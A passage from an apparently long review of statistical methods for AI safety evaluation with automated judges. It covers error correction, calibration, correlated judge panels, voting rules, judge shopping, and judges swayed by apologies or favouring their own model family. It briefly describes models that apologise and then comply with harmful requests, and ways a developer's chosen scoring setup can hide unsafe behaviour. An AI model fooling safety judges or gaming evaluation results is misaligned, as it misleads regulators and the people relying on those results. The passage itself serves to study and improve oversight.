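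### How many human labels it takes

Nobody knows a judge's specificity exactly. Suppose people have labelled 100 answers as safe and the judge left 95 of them unflagged. The 95% confidence interval for the specificity runs from about 0.89 to 0.98. Putting those two values into the formula gives corrected rates from about 1% to 13%. A regulator with a limit of 5% couldn't tell from this evidence whether the model met it.

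That range treats the sensitivity and the flagged rate as known. Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for all three sources of uncertainty. For 1,000 scored answers and a calibration set of 100 answers labelled safe and 100 labelled unsafe, their formula gives about 2% to 15%. They tested the method with 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true rates. Their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the ordinary interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few settings.

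Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 human labels bring the interval below 10 percentage points. The interval is that narrow partly because the corrected rate in the example is zero, so half the interval falls below zero and gets cut off. When they used a judge to estimate how often people prefer one chatbot over another, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

Adding labels improves precision only slowly. In the 12% example, testers would need about 670 labelled safe answers to get within two percentage points, even if they had scored unlimited answers and knew the sensitivity exactly. Precision also depends on which answers are labelled. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between safe and unsafe answers, which here would put nearly four safe answers in the calibration set for every unsafe one.

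With that much human labour available, a tester could skip the judge and have people label a random sample of the model's answers. Lee and colleagues found that, on the chatbot preferences, this would have given a more precise result than the corrected judge for all seven judges they compared. On an easier test, the corrected judge was more precise.

Prediction-powered inference combines the two approaches. The judge scores every answer, people label a random sample, and the analyst subtracts the average difference between judge and humans in that sample from the judge's overall rate. A tuned version weights the judge's scores according to how closely they follow the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Their formulas give the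 following standard errors for the 12% example, with 200 randomly chosen human labels and an unlimited number of judged answers.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.3 |
| Human labels alone | 2.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 1.5 |

The most useful calibration data for a single model are human labels for a random sample of that model's own answers. A calibration disclosure rule that required only a judge's general error rates would leave out these labels. General error rates still help a reader who has only a published score and cannot get answers labelled.

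### Why error rates go stale

An error rate is specific to one judge and one collection of answers. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the new data contain a larger or smaller share of harmful answers than the calibration set, as long as the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless answers stay the same. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that case, because the average difference between the judge's and humans' ratings changes with the share of harmful answers.

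But the hedged answers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell noticed in newer models can violate that condition. Suppose a judge catches 95% of blatantly harmful answers and 50% of hedged ones. If two-thirds of the harmful answers in the calibration set were blatant, the judge's measured sensitivity would be 0.80. If a newer model hedges in 80% of its harmful answers, the sensitivity falls to 0.59, although the judge hasn't changed. The 12% flagged now corresponds to a true rate of 13%, but anyone using the old error rates would still report 9.3%.

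There is evidence that judges behave differently with different models. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) checked about 80 replies from each of 12 models and found that kappa was lower for models with higher rates of successful attacks (a correlation of −0.96). Kappa was lowest, at 0.71, for a very small model that often replied incoherently. The judge's stated confidence gave little indication of when kappa would be low. Vulnerable models also tended to be small, so the experiment can't show which property lowered kappa.

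In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the most accurate model from each company to grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each judge inflated the scores of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. They conclude that testers should calibrate each pairing of judge and model separately.

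Fiedler shows how badly a comparison can go wrong when the judge's error rates aren't measured separately for each model. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. Prediction-powered inference, with labels from each model's own answers, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. A developer who reused last year's error rates to show that its new model is safer than the old one would take the same risk.

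Changes to the judge are easier to handle than changes to the answers it grades. Companies update their models, so the judge behind a published result may no longer behave as it did (*The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, 2026). Testers who have kept their labelled answers can use them to measure the new judge's error rates without any new human labelling. When the answers change, people have to label new ones. A disclosure rule could therefore reasonably require new error rates with every judge update, and new labels with every major new model being tested.

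Researchers already use the correction in ordinary work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to sort 65,704 pairs of comments from scientific reviews into similar and dissimilar, and estimates the model's error rates from 164 labelled pairs. The specificity of 0.968 comes from three mistakes in 94 pairs. The paper's intervals account for that small sample, and the paper acknowledges its assumption that the error rates are constant across all the pairs.

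### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two documents on the statistics of AI testing in 2026. NIST's *New Report* introduces AI 800-3, which separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is harder to estimate and has wider uncertainty intervals, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Likewise, "unsafe on 3% of these 500 prompts" is a narrower claim than "unsafe on 3% of requests like these". Having only 500 prompts adds uncertainty beyond any that comes from the judge.

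AI 800-3 also recommends mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability. NIST demonstrated them on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and they often gave narrower intervals than simple averages. Mixed models rely on more assumptions, though some can be checked against the data.

The other document, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks more broadly. NIST took comments on a draft until 31 March 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft advises testers to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims beyond what a benchmark covers, according to Executive Gov, a news site about the US government. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that these practices are voluntary.

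The clearest official advice on automated judges is in *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. Under this advice, outside testers should validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, check the judge's bias and calibration, and document each change they make while refining a test. But the document mainly covers tests of models' capabilities and expressly excludes safeguard testing, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, so its advice doesn't formally apply to most of the safety metrics discussed here. The advice would be simple to extend to safeguard tests, since validating a judge works the same way in both cases.

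### Testing a proposed threshold

Failure-First, a research project on AI safety testing, has published a proposal, written by an AI agent, to set minimum standards for judges. A judge used for regulatory purposes would need at least 85% accuracy and a kappa of at least 0.60, measured on at least 100 labelled answers. Lower thresholds would apply to published benchmarks and research. These figures come largely from the project's experience with very small judges, two of which it checked on 20 answers each. According to the proposal itself, the figures need wider testing.

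Suppose 5% of a model's answers are unsafe. A random sample of 100 answers would then contain about five unsafe ones, but could easily contain two or eight. Three judges might rate a sample with exactly five unsafe answers as follows.

| Results on 5 unsafe and 95 safe answers | Accuracy | Kappa | Meets the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags nothing | 95% | 0 | No |
| Catches 3, with 1 false alarm | 97% | 0.65 | Yes |
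| Catches all 5, with 10 false alarms | 90% | 0.46 | No |

Adding a kappa threshold rules out the judge that flags nothing, which would pass on accuracy alone. But the combined threshold accepts a judge that misses two of the five harmful answers and rejects one that finds them all. A regulator mainly worried about missed harm would prefer the judge that was rejected. The accepted judge's sensitivity is also very uncertain, because finding three of five harmful answers gives an estimate of 60% with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%.

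Kappa also depends on the share of unsafe answers in the sample. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 has an expected kappa of 0.55 when 5% of the answers are unsafe and 0.75 when half are, so it fails on the first sample and passes on the second. A developer could therefore get this judge approved by choosing a sample with more unsafe answers.

Stratified sampling, in which testers decide in advance how many safe and unsafe answers to include, partly solves this problem. Failure-First calls for such a sample and for results by category. With 50 unsafe answers, of which the judge flags 40, the interval for sensitivity shrinks to between about 66% and 90%. But if the total stays at 100, only 50 safe answers remain for measuring specificity. If the judge leaves 48 of those unflagged, the specificity could be anywhere from about 86% to over 99%, and the corrected rate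 in the 12% example could be anywhere from zero to more than 14%.

A better rule would set a separate minimum for each class, perhaps 100 unsafe answers and several hundred safe ones. It would also apply separate thresholds to the lower ends of the intervals for sensitivity and specificity. A judge that had done well on only a handful of examples would then fail until someone tested it on more. The developer could still disclose kappa and accuracy as descriptions if it also gave the proportions of safe and unsafe answers.

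If 5% of answers are unsafe, people would have to label about 2,000 random answers to find 100 unsafe ones. Taking the unsafe examples only from answers that the judge has already flagged would make its measured sensitivity 100% by construction. Testers can instead sample flagged and unflagged answers separately and weight the results to match the whole test. This is valid, but unsafe answers are rare among the unflagged ones. For the judge above, the rate is about 1.1%, so labelling 500 unflagged answers would find only five or six misses.

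People also disagree about what counts as unsafe. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that rating criteria often allow more than one valid interpretation, but the usual procedure reduces several human ratings to one "gold" label. A judge whose rating of a borderline answer follows another valid interpretation is then marked wrong. Failure-First would require at least three independent annotators for regulatory use and would treat low agreement among them as a sign that the task is ambiguous. That seems sensible, though it triples the labelling work.

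### How many judges a panel is worth

The errors of most panels overlap in part, and a formula from survey sampling measures how much that costs. When n judges have equally variable errors and each pair's errors have correlation r, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times that of a single judge. Independent judges would achieve the same variance with a panel of

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

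Five judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more judges barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / r, here about 1.7.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine models from seven families, used as judges. Their tasks included deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled each item. In the main experiment r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas Kohli's simulation of independent judges predicted fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

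Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.9. Rewording the prompt made no real difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Some of this correlation may come from the human labels. If the majority label on an item is debatable, several judges can reasonably disagree with it and all be marked wrong, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But even on the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.7 independent ones. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, so people's errors overlap too, though less.

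Other measurements gave similar results. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges counted as about two on the same kinds of task. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt counted as 2.6. Their correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on a standard set of multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may get worse as judges improve.

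Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models from two vendors and found that their errors were still correlated.

Few of these tasks involve safety. The closest is a check by Li and colleagues on 1,000 online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. They measured how varied a panel's errors were, expressed as a number of independent human labels. The panel scored 2.8 on toxicity, compared with 4.2 to 6.5 for the panels on the language tasks. This is only one dataset, with a different set of judges, but it gives no reason to expect more independence in safety work.

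A panel's members can be chosen to overlap less. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two, which raised this measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved accuracy. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. A rule requiring the most accurate judges would therefore tend to produce a redundant panel. Choosing a less redundant one requires labelled answers on which to compare the judges' mistakes, so evaluator diversity depends on calibration.

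### Rules for combining verdicts

A panel's verdicts must be combined into one number, and the choice of rule can matter more than the choice of judges. In the table below, three judges, each with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, score a model whose true unsafe rate is 5%. The last column assumes the judges share a single verdict on 40% of answers and judge the rest independently, which gives r = 0.4.

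| Rule | Harm caught (independent) | False alarms (independent) | Reported rate (independent) | Reported rate (r = 0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average the three rates | 80% | 5% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Majority vote | 90% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Any judge flags | 99% | 14% | 18.5% | 14.6% |
| All judges flag | 51% | 0.01% | 2.6% | 5.0% |

Averaging evens out differences between strict and lenient judges but leaves the bias they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a shared error moves the average without causing disagreement that could reveal it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports one such bias. Automated judges' ratings of how wordy an answer was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Adding more judges of the same type would only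 have confirmed the automated ratings.

Majority voting improves on a single judge in both respects if the errors are independent. If they aren't, it can do worse. For example, if three judges are each wrong on 10% of answers and exactly two of them share every mistake, the majority is wrong on 15%. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the general result that a majority vote has at most twice the average error of its members.

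Majority votes often do about as well as the best single judge or somewhat worse. Kohli's panel scored 72.0% against 71.8% for its best member on one dataset, but 77.7% against 84.2% on another. The best three-judge jury in *SLMJury* (2026) beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. When 15 models answered questions about Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote couldn't identify which. In *SynthAVE*, however, the panel beat every individual judge. These comparisons slightly favor the single judge, because identifying the best one requires human labels.

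Flagging an answer when any judge flags it catches nearly all the harm, but with three independent judges and 5% false alarms each, the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. This would badly inflate a published safety metric, so the rule makes more sense for deciding which answers a person should read. Requiring all the judges to agree tends to make the metric too low, which would appeal to a developer who wanted a low number. With correlated judges, this second rule gives the correct 5.0% in the table, but only because the false alarms offset the 37% of harmful answers that it misses.

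More sophisticated weighting hasn't solved the problem. Kohli tried giving more accurate judges more weight, and also inferring each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement, without human labels. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. Inferring error rates from agreement would be an easier substitute for calibration, but it usually assumes independent errors, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that such estimates fail when models share errors.

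Agreement between overall rates is even weaker evidence. Failure-First ran two small judges on the same 58 cases, and both produced an attack success rate of 72.4%, although they gave the same verdict on only 32% of the cases.

A simpler solution is to treat the whole panel, including its voting rule, as one judge. Testers can run it on labelled answers, measure the sensitivity and specificity of its final verdicts and apply the usual correction. They don't need to assume anything about how the members' errors are related. A regulator that requires a panel could require the sensitivity and specificity of the panel as well as of each member.

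### Choosing a judge after seeing the scores

A developer with access to several judges can also pick the one that gives the lowest unsafe rate. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 10% and a developer has five judges. The developer corrects each judge's score using separate sets of 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers, so each estimate has a standard error of about three points. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of five independent estimates averages about 1.16 standard errors below the true rate, so a developer that published only the lowest would report about 6.5% on average.

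If a regulator had set a limit of 8%, a single judge chosen in advance would wrongly pass the model about 25% of the time. With five judges to choose from, at least one would pass it about 77% of the time. Being able to choose would help less if the judges had similar biases, because their scores would differ less. Uncorrected scores probably leave more room to pick a favorable result, since protocols have rated the same answers both 12% and 97% unsafe.

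*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* warns that the choice of judge can favour a desired conclusion whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a team might try a judge, think its verdicts look too harsh, and switch to one that seems more reasonable. The paper recommends reporting which judges the testers considered as well as which they used. Testers have the same freedom in choosing prompts, thresholds, voting rules and correction methods, and Fiedler warns against choosing the correction that gives the most favourable estimate. A developer that can choose its auditor could likewise look for one likely to give a favourable result.

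Preregistration would remove the choice by requiring the developer to file the judge's name and version, its prompt, the threshold and the rule for combining verdicts before scoring the model, and then to report the result from that setup whatever it was. The filing also needs to cover foreseeable problems, such as a company withdrawing the judge halfway through the test. A developer could still try every judge privately and then register the one that gave the best result. A regulator could prevent this by having the verifier pick the judge from an approved list after the developer has fixed the version of the model to be tested.

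With full reporting, the developer can try as many judges as it likes but has to publish every result. Readers then see the spread as well as the lowest figure. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software built around a model affects its measured safety, similarly reported results for every reasonable way of analysing its data. One effect was significant in all of these analyses, but an apparent safety improvement when several copies of a model worked together was significant in only 74.2% of them. Reporting a single analysis would have hidden this.

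Full reporting is harder to enforce, because an unreported run leaves no public record. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists selectively reported information among the risks for governments that rely on AI evaluations. An outside verifier can confirm a registered result by rerunning the named judge on the stored answers, but it would need the developer's internal logs to confirm that the developer tried no other judges.

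## Experiments that change the automated judge and keep the answers fixed

The simplest way to measure how much a safety metric depends on its judge is to score the same stored answers from a model with a different judge. Any difference in the result then comes from the scoring. Experiments of this kind show that changing the scoring protocol can move an unsafe rate by tens of percentage points and can reverse which of two models looks safer. In other experiments, two judges agreed almost perfectly, although in one case both judges' scores were far from those people gave.

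### Crossing five benchmarks with each other

Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran the most systematic of these experiments. They used five benchmarks, each with its own prompts and scoring protocol, and paired every prompt set with every protocol, for 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models: four ordinary chat models, three "abliterated" versions with their tendency to refuse removed, and six versions that other people had trained further, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five protocols scored that same answer.

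The unsafe rates had a median standard deviation of 0.155 (15.5 percentage points) across protocols with the prompts fixed, and 0.099 across prompt sets with the protocol fixed. The protocols differed most on ForbiddenQuestions' prompts. ForbiddenQuestions' own judge, a small model called ChatGLM2-6B, rated 97% of those answers unsafe, while the other four protocols rated 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe. ChatGLM2-6B also flagged nearly everything on the other prompt sets, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they compared models. Without it, the highest rate on ForbiddenQuestions' prompts is still almost four times the lowest.

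The protocols differed most on answers to HarmEval's prompts (a standard deviation of 0.197), which were selected with a classifier that detects toxic language. They differed least on answers to the prompts in StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, which ask for specific things that a judge can check. A regulator could therefore reduce disagreement between judges partly by choosing prompts that ask for specific, checkable things.

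The 13 models' safety rankings were stable at the extremes. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. In the middle, as the prompts and protocols changed, one finance model's rank varied over a range of nine places and two other specialised models' ranks over six each. Models that have lost their refusals are easy to identify, but the models near a regulator's limit are more likely to be in the middle, where rankings depended heavily on the test.

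Agreement also varied with the kind of harm. For each kind, Khan and Hadfield-Menell correlated the models' rankings on different benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.84 for fraud, but 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Privacy rankings correlated more strongly with rankings for other harms on the same benchmark (0.69) than with privacy rankings on other benchmarks. One recurring dispute concerned prompts about how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information. Under some protocols, any substantial explanation counts against the model, while under others the test is whether the answer contains usable steps. The benchmarks use different prompts for categories with the same name, so differences in scoring may not explain all of the disagreement.

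The evidence that protocols matter more than prompts is weaker than the two medians suggest. Changing the protocol mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and if the two mattered equally, a result of eight or more would occur by chance about 29% of the time. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used a test that also accounts for the size of the differences, and they call its result (p = 0.05) suggestive. Several of the models are variants of one another, so they aren't 13 independent cases. The models are also small. Each gave only one answer per prompt, so a second round of answers would have given somewhat different rates. These limits don't account for the gap between 12% and 45% on identical answers.

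### Separating the judge from its instructions

Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the judge, its instructions, the scale and the threshold together, so their design can't show which of these factors mattered. Other experiments varied one factor at a time.

*MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judge the same 190 replies under the same instructions. The two judges agreed on 83.7% of the replies, but GPT-4o classified 12.1% as complying with a harmful request and GPT-5.2 classified only 4.7% that way, so GPT-4o's rate was about two and a half times as high. In all 14 disagreements about compliance, GPT-4o counted the reply as compliant and GPT-5.2 didn't, so the disagreements didn't partly cancel out as random ones would have. *MUSE* uses GPT-5.2 as its judge, partly because GPT-4o was also writing the attacks and was one of the models under test. That is a good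 reason, but it doesn't establish which judge was more accurate.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) varied the instructions, rating scale and judge model separately. Changing the judge model caused the most variation. In a task that tested answers for accuracy, not harm, the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and design choices rarely affected that figure. The judges' leniency changed much more, by up to 56.1 points between models and by 28.9 points when the instructions were more detailed.

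The threshold for counting an answer as harmful can also greatly change the measured rate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o grade 1,040 answers for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. The harmful rate was 4.6% when every answer graded 3 or higher counted as harmful, and 1.3% when only the 5s did. The threshold made little difference with another judge prompt, which used a scale from 0 to 10, because GPT-4o gave mostly 0s and 10s.

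Some testers search each answer for refusal phrases instead of using a language model as the judge. *Safety Under Scaffolding* applied this method to answers that a language-model judge had already scored. The keyword method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the paper's five exploratory findings. The answers came from six leading models of February 2026, so the problem isn't confined to small open models. In a related experiment, asking the same questions in open form instead of as multiple choice changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. The switch affected both the answers and the scoring method, so the result is weaker evidence about judges.

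### Reversing which model looks safer

A regulator might care less about the exact rate than about whether a new model is safer than the old one, but even this comparison can depend on the judge. Wan and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 under an attack that adds computer-generated text to a harmful request. They scored the answers with eight commonly used evaluators: a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers and four GPT-4o judges with different instructions. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand. Six of the eight evaluators put the two models within one point of each other, and the other two disagreed about which model was safer.

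| Source of the labels | Llama 2, harmful answers | Llama 3, harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labeller | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful answers, and 14 of those were misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's classifier reads the answer without the request and flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs. Each tool's errors affected one model more than the other. After correction for multiple comparisons, the HarmBench difference could be due to chance, and a second human labeller might have judged different answers to be harmful.

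OpenAI's classifier also shows that an automated judge can flag about as many answers as a human does and still misclassify most of the harmful ones. It flagged 5.6% of all the answers, close to the human labeller's 4.6%, but it missed 35 of the 48 harmful answers and flagged 45 harmless ones.

Some disputes were about the definition of harm. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, which two evaluators flagged for violence and two others treated as parody. Human labels can't settle such a case until someone decides whether obvious jokes count as harm.

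*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives a more dramatic example from earlier research. A rule-based judge scored an attack as successful in 24% of attempts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, so Sonnet looked safer instead of Haiku.

### Judges swayed by apologies

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found a way to catch judges' mistakes without relying on human labels. They copied a model's answer, added a superficial phrase to the copy, and asked 11 judges which version was safer, when the correct answer was a tie. In one example, the copy begins with an apology and a statement that the chatbot can't respond, then gives the requested tweets promoting a conspiracy theory anyway.

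GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points, and GPT-4o by 83. Command R, a model from Cohere, preferred the version without the apology by 49 points, while the larger Command R Plus almost always correctly rated the two versions as tied. In a more realistic test, the two answers came from different models, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's answers. This changed that model's win rate by up to 15 points. Changing the order of the answers had a larger effect, up to about 30 points, but making the answers longer had little effect.

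All 11 judges are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The test had judges compare two answers, while most safety metrics grade one answer at a time. With only one answer to grade, there is no order to affect the result, and the effect of an apology might differ from 15 points.

The experiment reveals a problem for calibration disclosure. Suppose most of the safe answers in a labelled set contain an apology. A judge that only looks for apologies will score well on sensitivity and specificity, but it will wrongly pass a model that apologises and then complies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily more resistant to superficial wording. A developer could include edited pairs in its calibration tests, which would need little extra human labelling because the right verdict is known in advance.

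They also ran the judges twice on the same pairs. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, even with its randomness setting at zero. The changes mostly cancelled out, so the totals moved by less than one point. A difference of several points between two judges is therefore unlikely to come from this noise alone.

### Judges and their own model family

Automated judges may favour answers from the same model or from related ones. This bias would help any developer that grades its new model with one of its own. It is difficult to measure, though, because the favoured answers might actually be better.

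In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show that a judge's apparent bias toward its own model family can be misleading. They collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of open models on general prompts unrelated to safety. Each judge compared pairs of answers but never graded its own. All the judges tended to prefer Qwen's answers and to rate Yi's lower. As a result, Qwen's judge looked heavily biased and Yi's looked neutral when bias was measured as how much more support a judge gave its own family than it gave the others.

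Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. Yi's answers received 49.7% support from Yi's judge and 42.1% from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 points. All four model families showed such a difference, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points. The differences did not shrink when the analysis accounted for human preferences. Familiarity may partly explain them, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word.

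Hiding the models' names does little to reduce automated judges' preference for their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), an experiment on medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding who wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the effect.

Self-preference varies between judges. On a health benchmark, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while Llama judges showed no strong preference. The bias was smaller on criteria that a judge could easily verify. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to favour their own model families, while the small Llama 3 8B underrated itself.

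Evidence from safety tests is more mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that judges favoured models from their own families. However, it checked whether judges gave their own family lower failure rates than other families, and a similar comparison was misleading for Qwen and Yi.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had three judges grade the same 3,000 chatbot messages for psychological safety on scales from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave messages from Google's model an average of 4.14, while the GPT and Claude judges gave them 3.16. Keeman and Keeman call this gap self-preference, but some of it is general leniency, because Gemini scored all the messages about 0.7 higher than the other two judges did. They also describe Claude as mildly self-critical, because it scored messages from its own company's model 0.12 lower than the other judges did.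 But Claude scored the whole set about 0.6 lower, so it may have favored its own company's model relative to the rest.

A regulator could avoid most of this problem by barring developers from using a judge from the same family as the model under test. For closed models, outsiders may not know which models share training data, so the ban would probably have to cover every model from the same company.

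### People disagree about harm too

Researchers usually use human labels to decide which judge is right, but people also disagree. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had several people label 225 prompts as safe or harmful. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55, and 27.5% of the prompts received a different label when someone labelled them again. The prompts were deliberately difficult, drawn from cases that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. On prompts this difficult, a judge whose labels differ from the reference a quarter of the time may be no worse than a second person.

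Some of the disagreement depends on who the raters are. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women rated AI-generated images as more harmful than men did, both to themselves and to others. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), labels for harmful posts about US elections varied with the raters' worldviews. Adding more raters from the same group, like adding similar judges to a panel, would make the labels more consistent but not more representative.

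Language models agreed with each other more than people did in the election experiment, but they still disagree fairly often. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) had several models label examples from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the examples, and models from the same family disagreed too. The paper estimates that relabelling the dataset with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. That estimate assumes people would disagree at least as much as the models did, which nobody tested on this dataset.

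### Why some judges agree

In *aiXamine*, the scores from GPT-oss-120B and Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of 0.985, which is the strongest evidence that the choice of judge hardly matters. This seems to conflict with unsafe rates that differ fourfold, but what the correlation compares explains why both results can hold.

Each *aiXamine* score is an average over hundreds or thousands of answers, so opposite mistakes can cancel out. The scores also vary widely across 121 models and nine areas of testing, some of which use factual questions with known answers. Two judges can easily agree that a model scoring 50 is worse than one scoring 95. A correlation is also unaffected by a constant difference between judges. If Gemma had scored every model ten points lower than GPT-oss, the correlation would have been 1. Tests with their own dedicated judge or a fixed scoring rule may not have changed much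 between the two runs, which would raise the correlation further.

Much of the disagreement between judges may well be this kind of constant difference. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that its judges differed mostly in the overall level of their scores, and that this variation cancelled out when testers compared one model with another. Variation from the auditor, the model that conducted the test, did not cancel out. A single judge may therefore be enough to show that one model is safer than another, provided the judge has no blind spot that affects one of them more. But a legal limit such as "no more than 5% unsafe" depends on the overall level of the scores, where judges differ most.

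Judges also agree more when the question is concrete. The three judges in Keeman and Keeman's experiment mostly agreed on whether a conversation involved a crisis, scoring 0.80 on a scale similar to kappa. They agreed much less on whether the chatbot had responded with real empathy, scoring 0.24. Fraud and privacy differ in a similar way, since it is easier to recognise instructions for a scam than to decide when an explanation becomes an invasion of privacy.

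Judges built for different purposes can agree barely more often than chance would predict. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) ran seven safety judges on the same answers and found an overall kappa of about 0.23. The kappa between StrongREJECT, which grades compliance, and a Claude-based safety judge was only 0.033, while two judges based on language models reached 0.668. The experiment then dropped every answer that one to four of the seven judges had flagged. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but a judge's error rate on them will probably be lower than on ordinary answers.

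Two automated judges can agree closely and both be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human raters on 242 customer-service conversations. On a measure of how safely the automated agent handled actions that can't be undone, the judges' average scores for telecom conversations were 0.199 and 0.186. The main human rater's average was 0.993, and two other people's averages were at least 0.79. A regulator who saw only the judges' scores would have had no reason to doubt them. The judges sometimes treated transferring the call to a person as a failure even when it was the safe choice, such as when a customer has a locked SIM card.

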